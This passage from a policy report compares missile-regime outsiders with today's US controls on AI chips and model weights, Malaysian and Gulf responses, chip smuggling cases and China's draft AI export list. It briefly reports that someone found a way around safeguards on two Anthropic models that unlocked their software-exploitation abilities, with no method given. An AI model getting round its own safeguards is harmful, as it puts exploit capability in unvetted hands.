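| India | New strategic partner | Small | Nuclear trade, then membership | In every regime except the NSG |
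| Pakistan | Partner against terrorism, distrusted on nuclear exports | Small | None specifically for its controls | Outside all four regimes |
| Kazakhstan | Friendly, but also close to Russia and China | Small | Formal recognition | In the NSG, formal MTCR adherent |
| China | Rival on security, major trading partner | Large | Sanctions waivers and nuclear cooperation | In the NSG, outside the other three |

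India and Pakistan are the most useful pair to compare because both had nuclear weapons, had refused to sign the NPT, and tightened their laws soon after Resolution 1540. Pakistan got nothing like India's nuclear exemption, so copying the lists was clearly not enough to earn one. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly to balance China, and it had good reason to distrust Pakistan after A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad. Either difference could explain why only India got the exemption.

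Pakistan also shows that a state can adopt the lists without a large reward. China did the same with chemicals in 1995, when it had a treaty obligation but no known American offer. From 2004 the UN legally required every state to introduce export controls, and the regimes' lists were the obvious models. For a country with few missile goods to sell, that requirement and the fear of another scandal may be enough reason to write a list into law.

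Adopting a list is easier than turning down customers, however, and Israel is the only one of the four whose record of refusing sales can be compared with China's. Israel seems to have followed the missile rules more closely than China. Its good relations with Washington are the obvious explanation, but they did not stop it from selling missile parts to South Africa or planning to service China's Harpy drones. Israel changed course when the United States threatened sanctions in 1991, and again when the United States suspended military projects in 2005.

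American leverage therefore seems to explain Israel's conduct better than friendship alone. Israel received billions of dollars in American military aid each year and built American technology into many of its weapons. The United States could withhold both with fairly little harm to itself. With China, its main inducement for missile restraint was access to satellite launches, which American manufacturers also wanted. Israel's government also has fewer exporters to supervise, and its defence ministry knows most of them. China had to control hundreds of thousands of trading companies, including small private ones with no American business to lose.

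The four cases don't show how much rewards mattered apart from good relations with Washington, because the United States gave the largest rewards to states it already wanted as partners. In India the two changed together. It opposed the MTCR while it was estranged from the United States and under sanctions, and adopted the rules when both its relations and the American offer improved. The cases also don't show how India, Pakistan or Kazakhstan would have behaved with a large missile industry and eager foreign buyers. None of the four was a rival of the United States when it adopted the rules, so they don't show whether a large and dependable reward would have persuaded a rival to enforce them.

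## Outsiders and today's controls on AI chips and model weights

Israel, India, Pakistan and Kazakhstan followed lists that a group of states had agreed on. No group has agreed on a list for AI chips or for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The United States wrote its own rules, has changed them repeatedly since 2022, and applies them to many goods that never enter American territory. An outside government therefore faces a different choice from the one China faced with missiles, because American rules may bind its companies before it adopts any controls.

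### How the chip entries work

The American control list gives every item a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Computers and circuit boards that contain these chips fall under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls, first restricted these chips in October 2022 and revised the thresholds a year later.

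The thresholds use two numbers. The first, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second, performance density, is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

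According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, covers any chip that scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92. A second part, 3A090.b, covers some chips with lower scores or densities. For example, a chip that does 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 3,200, so 3A090.a covers it only if its density is at least 5.92.

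| Chip area | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 6.4 | 3A090.a |
| 800 mm² | 4.0 | 3A090.b |
| 2,100 mm², over several pieces of silicon | 1.5 | Neither |

Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by dividing a design that scores 15,000 into four small chips that score 3,750 each, which the buyer could wire together again. Dividing the chip lowers the score but leaves the density unchanged, so the small chips stay on the list.

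Like the missile regime's thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, the chip thresholds are based on what the item can do, not on the buyer's stated use. But the missile thresholds have lasted for decades, while the United States revised its chip thresholds within a year.

### An entry for model weights that nobody had to obey

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau added an entry for model weights, 4E091, as part of the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The Bureau used training computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

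The entry explains how to count the operations used in training. For each piece of training data, a simple model needs about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to adjust the weights. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion pieces of text, would need 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the control. With 40 trillion pieces, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ and require a licence.

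A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on text written by a larger one. The entry therefore also counted the larger model's training if that model's weights were unpublished and its text made up more than a tenth of the smaller model's training.

The Bureau exempted published weights because anyone could already download them. It also exempted models made by giving a published model a limited amount of further training. Closed models less capable than the best published one were exempt too, since anyone who might steal them could download a better model instead.

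Under this last exemption, a Chinese company could have taken closed American models off the control list by publishing a better model of its own, whereas a state outside the missile regime cannot remove an item from the Annex. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Chinese companies now lead in open models. It describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and planned to release in full that month.

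The Bureau adopted a presumption of denial for the weights it controlled, much like the missile regime's policy for Category I. It reasoned that people can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak could be permanent. The presumption did not apply to the United States or 18 favoured places, most of them American allies. Users elsewhere could still send questions to an American model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict remote access.

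The rule also covered weights produced abroad. If a British company trained a large enough model on chips subject to American controls, the weights fell under American export law, although the company might qualify for an exception.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the Bureau promised a formal notice and a replacement. The rule was not formally removed until 19 November 2026. Its control on model weights was therefore in US regulations for 22 months, but for most of that time the government had told officials not to enforce it.

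### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two models without using the list. It sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. This reportedly let users access the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

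Fortune (2026) noted that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It then withdrew all the controls in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented".

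With this order, the department for the first time treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court.

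No foreign government could have copied this control, because the letter bound one company, named two products and offered no published threshold that another country could write into law for similar models. The voluntary framework under which American developers now show the government new models is no easier to follow. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says that the White House does not plan to publish the framework and that it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. China's unpublished missile controls of the 1990s caused the same difficulty for foreign governments.

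Allies also learned that good relations with Washington did not protect their access. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that the producing state can now withdraw access within days. No ally had an assurance for AI models comparable to Israel's exemption from missile sanctions.

### The rules in force in December 2026

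The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and has no entry for model weights. It mainly targets Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips but rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

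Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant if total processing performance, added up across linked sites, exceeds 12 million. That threshold equals 2,500 chips that each score 4,800, or fewer of the faster chips now on sale.

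The control also applies when the chips stay where they are. If a data centre in Norway bought 5,000 controlled chips for Norwegian customers and a year later wanted to rent 3,000 of them to a Chinese internet company, it would need an American licence. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one.

The rule also restores the older licence requirements for chips sent to several groups of countries, including China and much of the Middle East. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports them.

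### One state's list

A common list of AI chips would fit best under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use electronics. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block such a list. The diffusion rule placed its chip and model-weight controls under "regional stability", a heading the United States can use without agreement in any regime. Some allies have added their own controls, notably the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines, but each did so under national law.

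*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes the American chip controls as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". The controls resemble such a regime more in purpose than in form. They offer other countries no membership, no shared notices of refused sales and no procedure for declaring adherence. They can also change much faster than controls set by the regimes. The United States released its November rule on a Sunday and put it into force that Thursday.

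The United States' foreign direct product rule treats many goods made abroad as American if their makers used American technology or equipment. If a Malaysian company buys an AI chip made in Taiwan, reselling it to a Chinese company requires an American licence, even if the chip has never been in the United States. For missiles, by contrast, the United States had no authority to require a licence for a Chinese gyroscope and could only punish the Chinese exporter after the sale.

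An outsider can therefore write the thresholds into its own law, accept conditions in return for chips, or do nothing and leave its companies to obey US rules. Most governments combine these responses.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's disputed status keeps it out of all four regimes, but it applies their lists through its own law. Its list of strategic high-tech commodities follows the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the regimes' lists. Taiwanese law also requires exporters to get a licence before supplying certain foreign entities, and in June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to them.

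Taiwan matters more to AI controls than any other outsider because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan also gives up more by complying than Kazakhstan, which had few missile parts to sell, because TSMC loses orders when it turns away Chinese chip designers.

The United States rewarded this in the diffusion rule. Taiwan was one of the 18 places whose companies could generally obtain the most advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau said it chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose firms would use AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its partners. This was the closest that American AI rules have come to the status of "MTCR adherent". But it came from an agency's regulation rather than an act of Congress, and it ended with the rest of the rule. Taiwan lost little, since the November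 2026 rule does not require a licence for ordinary chip sales to Taiwan.

TSMC must follow American rules as well as Taiwanese law. One American rule requires chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless the designer has American approval or the chip passes certain other tests. The November rule narrowed those tests, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters.

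This makes it hard to say how much Taiwan's own controls add. If TSMC refuses a Chinese order, it may be obeying Taiwan, the United States or both. Taiwan's controls probably matter most for goods with too little American technology for the United States to claim authority over them.

### Malaysia

Malaysia, which also belongs to none of the regimes, has come closest to copying the American chip list. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a permit requirement for AI chips of American origin. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), contains an entry, 3U090, with the same thresholds as the American entry 3A090, including the density figure of 5.92. Its technical notes on calculating a chip's score also follow the American model.

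Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, copied the US thresholds but not the policy behind them. The United States restricts AI chips to China for both commercial and military use because it wants to limit China's AI industry. MITI's directive rests on a catch-all clause about weapons of mass destruction in Malaysia's 2010 Strategic Trade Act. An exporter must notify the ministry 30 days in advance only if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips in connection with such weapons or their delivery systems.

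Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur wants to sell 500 AI chips to a Chinese online retailer that will use them to train a shopping assistant. The chips meet the thresholds of 3U090, but the directive does not appear to require a notice because nobody has reason to suspect a weapons programme. The sale would still need an American licence.

The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports* reported that the ministry had announced an immediate permit requirement for all exports of high-performance American chips, but the directive itself doesn't mention American origin and covers chips from anywhere. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a law firm's commentary, concluded that it was still unclear how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies. Officials have some discretion, because MITI's *Industry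 Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* leaves it to the ministry's trade secretariat to tell each applicant whether it needs a permit.

When a permit is needed, the company must attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. For an American chip, Malaysia in effect checks that the United States has already agreed. The ministry therefore doesn't have to judge the buyer alone, and Malaysian customs helps enforce American licensing.

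In July 2025 the ministry said it was reviewing whether to add American AI chips to Malaysia's regular control list, which would require a permit regardless of what the exporter knew about the buyer. It had apparently not done so by July 2026, when Malaysia's notification, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described the chips as "unlisted" goods. Malaysia cited Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction as the international basis for the measure, and did not cite any commitment to the United States.

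Copying the list with identical thresholds did not win Malaysia a lasting exemption. Sixteen months after the directive, the United States placed it among the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips. One reason may be that the directive left the most common kind of sale to China largely outside its scope. The decision could also reflect doubts about enforcement, since the Bureau gave diversion as its reason.

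### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states took the second course. Both needed American licences for AI chips from October 2023, when the United States extended its controls to a group of countries it had originally listed over concerns about missile technology. The diffusion rule would have set a national limit on computing power for each, which a government could raise by giving the United States assurances.

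When President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the White House announced that the country had promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

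The Emirati promise is a political pledge like those China made in the 1990s. The conditions on the chips are more specific, but they bind the companies through American licences. Neither required the Emirates or Saudi Arabia to add 3A090 to its own control list. If G42 broke its conditions, the United States could refuse the next shipment, but an Emirati prosecutor could not act without an Emirati law.

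This arrangement may be easier to enforce than a copied list because the United States deals with two large buyers whose sites it knows, and both want more of a product that few others can supply. But the conditions cover only the chips that these buyers receive, not those that a small trader in Dubai obtains elsewhere, and they last only as long as the buyer needs American chips.

The bargain also resembles the American offer of satellite launches to China, because the seller wants the trade too. American companies protested against the diffusion rule, and a government that knows this may doubt that the United States would stop selling.

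### Evidence of diversion

The firmest figures on smuggling come from American prosecutions. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It said they had shipped 400 A100 chips before investigators stopped two further consignments. An A100 scores 4,992, just above the export control threshold. Together the 400 chips score about 2 million, about a sixth of the 12 million that now counts as significant computing in a data centre.

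A case announced in Texas the following month was much larger. Prosecutors said a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty. At about $30,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips. If each had the H100's score of nearly 16,000, their combined score would be more than six times the data-centre threshold.

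In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government valued the servers at $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, not of breaking an AI chip control. Singapore applies the regimes' lists without belonging to the regimes, but its ministers said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. China has said much the same about American sanctions. Singapore nevertheless prosecuted the men under its own law.

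A second Singapore case, involving the company Megaspeed, has become a political dispute in Washington. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on an investigation into Megaspeed and that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled it.

The American rules apply abroad, but these cases show that they still have to be enforced. The total number of chips smuggled can't be inferred from the cases, because only detected smuggling can be prosecuted. The cases also aren't evidence that Malaysia or Singapore is especially lax, since both are large centres of the electronics trade and would attract smugglers even with average enforcement.

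Chips are also hard to track after a sale. Ansari notes that the controls depend on someone verifying the end use, detecting diversion through third countries and stopping restricted users from renting equivalent computing, but provide no way to do any of this. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, Malaysian licensing officers must rely mainly on documents, inspections and tips, much as China's commerce ministry did in 2004.

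## Whether China would follow an allied consortium's AI controls

Malaysia and the Gulf states seem to have accepted American chip rules mostly so they could keep buying the chips. China is the country those rules are meant to keep the chips from. If the United States and its allies set up a joint AI project with its own control list, China would have less to gain from copying that list than it had from copying the one for nuclear goods. It might still copy part of it, because the Chinese government now worries about some of the same dangers.

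### What a consortium might control

An allied AI consortium is still hypothetical, but Belfield (2024) describes a possible design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would share the cost of the largest computing clusters and train the most advanced models on them. Belfield calls this an allied public-private partnership and compares it to the US-led F-35 fighter programme, which allies helped to fund. The US government would make the main decisions after consulting the other members, and the clusters would be in the United States.

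The partnership could keep its model weights to itself and let people in member countries use the models over the internet. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in those countries and monitor them to prevent copying. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership.

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell advanced chips in large numbers only to states that followed common safety and security rules for AI. He models it on the safeguards rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international AI agency would check compliance, and a state that failed the check would lose access to the chips until it complied. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long.

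In principle, this gives China a way to earn chips that the current controls deny it. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the general hostility between the two sides, China's objections to the chip controls and the fear of Chinese espionage. He also writes that the agreement and the partnership would still keep China from competing at the cutting edge. If China can't pass the check whatever it does, the offer of chips gives it no reason to adopt the rules. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) weakened their offer in a similar way after 2004 by never saying how much China's enforcement had to improve.

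*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. It would instead have the United States and China lead the agreement together. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American export control entry for model weights. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10²². The two governments would be the first members of the governing council, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body.

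The outsider in this draft is Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty alongside China because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would be much stronger than adherence to the MTCR, because that involves no inspections.

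Scher and colleagues propose a different arrangement for China, one that gives it a veto. They argue that any workable agreement has to accommodate China's strategic interests. A veto would answer China's complaint that others had written the missile regime's rules without it.

### Export limits, safeguards and training limits

A state outside the consortium could copy three kinds of rule. Export limits would require a Chinese company to get a licence before selling AI chips or transferring model weights to, for example, a company in Iran. Safeguards could require Chinese developers to protect their models' weights from theft and test the models for dangerous abilities before release. Training limits would stop Chinese developers from building models above a certain size or ability.

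China's missile record is evidence only about export limits, because the MTCR restricts what a state sells, not what it builds for its own forces. China kept developing missiles while it copied the regime's list, and India kept its missiles when it joined. Argentina and South Africa ended missile programmes, but the regime's Guidelines and list did not require them to.

For training limits, Scher and colleagues look to arms control treaties, citing the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The states that accepted these limits had negotiated them, and their rivals accepted limits too. A state that copied a training limit without joining the agreement would have no assurance that its rivals were also restraining themselves.

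China would also have to give up much more than some exports. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit in the draft treaty would bar China from training runs as large as one that a Chinese company has already completed.

### China's draft list of AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers technologies for large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. It invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies that want to export any of the listed technologies must first register and state the recipient, country, intended use and expected value.

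The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the malicious-code tools could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and that they could endanger humanity as a whole as well as China if non-state groups obtained them (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The spokesperson also said that China wanted to talk with other countries about the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it.

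*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

For models that contain restricted technology, the rules depend on how the company takes the model abroad.

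| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign users reach the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, licence required |

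The exemption in the third row largely cancels the licence requirement in the fourth. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so a company that has published a model's weights can install the model for any foreign customer without a licence. The requirement therefore matters mainly for models whose weights are unpublished.

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad. This changed little for their users. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

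### The argument from precedent

Someone who expects China to follow the consortium's export limits could argue as follows:

1. China and the consortium both fear that dangerous AI will spread to third parties.
2. The consortium publishes a control list that anyone can copy.
3. It offers China something valuable in return.
4. Copying the list costs China little.
5. China copied other groups' lists under similar conditions, so it will probably copy this one.

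The nuclear lists of 1997 and 1998 are the best precedent. China had accepted the underlying obligation in a treaty, the list was public, and the United States withheld nuclear cooperation until China had adopted regulations. The missile case fits less well, because China refused the American offer of 1998 and published its list four years later for several reasons.

There is fairly strong evidence that China shares the allies' fear of AI tools that write malicious code. Such tools can be used against Chinese power stations as easily as American ones, so China has its own reason to control them, much as it had a reason to stop nuclear materials from reaching North Korea. By contrast, China did not fear the missiles it helped Pakistan build.

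But the draft list also reflects commercial and strategic rivalry. The same announcement would ban exports of some technologies for making advanced solar panels and for cell and gene therapy, fields in which China may want to protect its industry as well as its security. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the whole proposal as an attempt to limit transfers of tools China considers vital to competing with the United States. The fear of spread therefore explains the entries on cyberattack tools much better than the rest.

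The consortium could publish a control list, although the United States published none when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A list based on training computation would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and about 10²⁵ the year after. China left its missile list unchanged for 22 years. If it left an AI list unchanged for even two or three, the list would miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

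China seems to expect its own export control list to need updating. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry says that most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds and that officials will remove technologies as they become outdated. An entry defined by what a model can do, such as writing malicious code, may last longer than one defined by computation, but it is harder to apply because companies and officials must agree on a test.

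Access to chips is the obvious inducement, and the allies control chips more tightly than the nuclear suppliers ever controlled nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A supplier's threat to withhold a product is more credible when the buyer can't buy it elsewhere.

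For the offer to work, the United States would also have to deliver the chips once China complied. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as divided between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the chip controls, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Neither extreme suits this bargain, because in a broad trade deal the United States might sell the chips for concessions unrelated to AI, and under strict enforcement China could not earn them at all. China may also doubt that the United States would keep refusing sales that American chipmakers want.

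The value of the offer will also fall as China learns to make better chips. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years or decades from making the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. *Understanding China's Export Controls*, a report by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, includes a chapter by Douglas Fuller on how Huawei is helping to build a semiconductor industry that sanctions cannot stop. Fuller warns that the American controls may end up making China's technology sector more capable.

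Belfield also proposes offering rivals information. A project with many members has to tell its members when a large training run will start and share the results of its safety tests, and it could pass some of this on to China. That might reassure a government that fears a surprise, but it is a modest reward for giving up exports.

China would lose very little by banning exports of malicious-code tools. The same is true of advanced AI chips, since it has too few for its own companies. Limits on model weights would hurt it much more. Chinese companies have won users abroad partly by giving their models away, and developers in many countries have turned to them as a cheaper alternative to American ones. The ministry's promise of automatic licences for published models suggests that it does not want to give up this advantage.

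All four conditions could hold for a short list of tools that both sides fear, but they do not hold for a list covering the weights of advanced models in general.

### Controls that target China itself

The main objection to the argument is that missile lists chiefly restrained what China sold to countries such as Pakistan and Iran, while the AI chip controls restrain what other countries sell to China. If China copied the American chip entry into its export law, Chinese companies would need a licence to export advanced chips, but the law would not cover imports, including American chips smuggled into Shenzhen. To help the United States enforce its controls, China would have to stop its own companies from buying the chips or renting them abroad, and it has no reason to do so.

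Under the older regimes, the United States also withheld reactors, satellites and missile technology from China, and China copied the lists anyway. But the United States offered to relax those restrictions if China restrained its sales to others. Belfield's plan would keep China behind in AI even if China sold nothing dangerous. China also had nuclear weapons and long-range missiles by the time it adopted the lists, so following them did not threaten its own forces.

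The consortium could reduce the problem by publishing a short list of AI tools that no responsible government wants terrorists or criminals to have, and dealing with chip sales to China under separate rules. China could then adopt the short list without endorsing the embargo. This might not be enough, because both sets of rules would still come from the same group of rivals. In 1998 China turned down a generous satellite offer partly because it disliked suppliers' cartels in general.

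Even if China did adopt similar controls, it might do so for its own reasons rather than to follow the consortium. Qiao-Franco and Creemers find that the main aim of China's export control system is now to deter and coerce other countries in economic conflicts. In the late 1990s, according to another chapter of their report, China developed its controls mainly to reflect the worldwide trend towards non-proliferation. The commerce ministry presents its AI proposal as ordinary practice, noting that all major economies control such technologies to some degree. China and the United States could therefore appear to be cooperating when they had each listed the same AI tool to keep it from the other.

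China is also offering other countries a group of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The ministry promised members easier exports when they need Chinese technology to build AI capacity, share technology or write common rules. In 2002 China had no comparable group for missile technology. A state that wants cheap models may now find it more useful to follow Chinese rules than allied ones.

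In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) wrote in July of a forthcoming AI dialogue between the United States and China. Li saw it as a sign that the rivalry was changing rather than easing, since both governments were tightening control over advanced AI. Talks could still be useful for a narrow control list, as they seem to have been for the nuclear dual-use list of 1998.

On this evidence, China will probably control exports of the AI tools it fears most, but it will choose which tools to list and when. It seems unlikely to restrict the publication of model weights in general at a consortium's request, and very unlikely to limit its own AI training while it is outside the consortium. These predictions don't apply to a treaty that limited both sides, since China would be a party to it.

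### If China copied the model-weight entry of 2025

If China now copied the American entry for model weights word for word into its own control list, the copy might achieve little, because the entry applies only above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts published weights.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If it used all of them on every piece of training text, it would reach the threshold after 6 trillion pieces. But developers often design large models to use only a small share of their weights at a time. If Kimi K3 used 50 billion, it would reach the threshold only after about 330 trillion pieces. Officials would need Moonshot's training records to know whether the model had reached it.

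Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, however, the exemption applies regardless of how much computation went into the model or what it can do. The entry would therefore cover neither Chinese models with public weights nor lightly retrained versions of them.

The entry would apply to Chinese models in two situations. A company that wanted to send unpublished weights to a data centre in Singapore a month before their release would need a licence, though it could avoid this by waiting until the release. A company that never published its model would also need a licence, but only until someone, most likely a Chinese rival, published a better model.

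Even if China adopted the American model-weight entry word for word and enforced it faithfully, the entry would restrain American developers much more than Chinese ones. The United States wrote it to protect closed American models from theft, and most of the strongest American models are closed. An entry for rocket engines covers the same engines in either country's law, but the model-weight entry's coverage depends on what companies choose to publish.

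China's own draft could be stricter in one respect, because it would ban exports of malicious-code tools without any computation threshold. The ban may also cover publication, since an automatic licence makes sense only for technology that China restricts rather than bans. The effect depends on whether officials apply the ban to general-purpose models that can write malicious code. They will have to decide soon, because the Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model available for download just as the ministries proposed the controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

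### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best recent example of a safeguard on a Chinese model came from a company, Moonshot. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, a week after the ministries published their draft. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

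Moonshot gave up some ability, which is a disadvantage in a competitive market. But the new model still scored 48 points higher than the previous one, which had scored only 33 percent. It could have gained 57.5 points without the safeguard, so the safeguard took away about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot's reasons for doing this are unclear. The company may have feared misuse, or it may have expected the Chinese government to restrict such abilities. The ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, but it did not name them. Moonshot may also have been thinking of foreign customers and governments. Fuller describes how the Chinese drone maker DJI announced its own export restrictions during the war in Ukraine, before the government acted, possibly to avoid trouble in Western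 markets. NORINCO's compliance programme had a similar commercial motive.

Companies with customers abroad may therefore adopt some of a consortium's safeguards even if the Chinese government adopts none. Such choices are easy to reverse, and a company that sells only in China has less reason to make them.

### How outsiders could check China's conduct

Other governments could read China's missile control list, but they depended mostly on intelligence to learn what Chinese companies shipped. Some checks available for AI are better than those for missiles, and some are worse.

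| What a foreign government wants to know | Missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|
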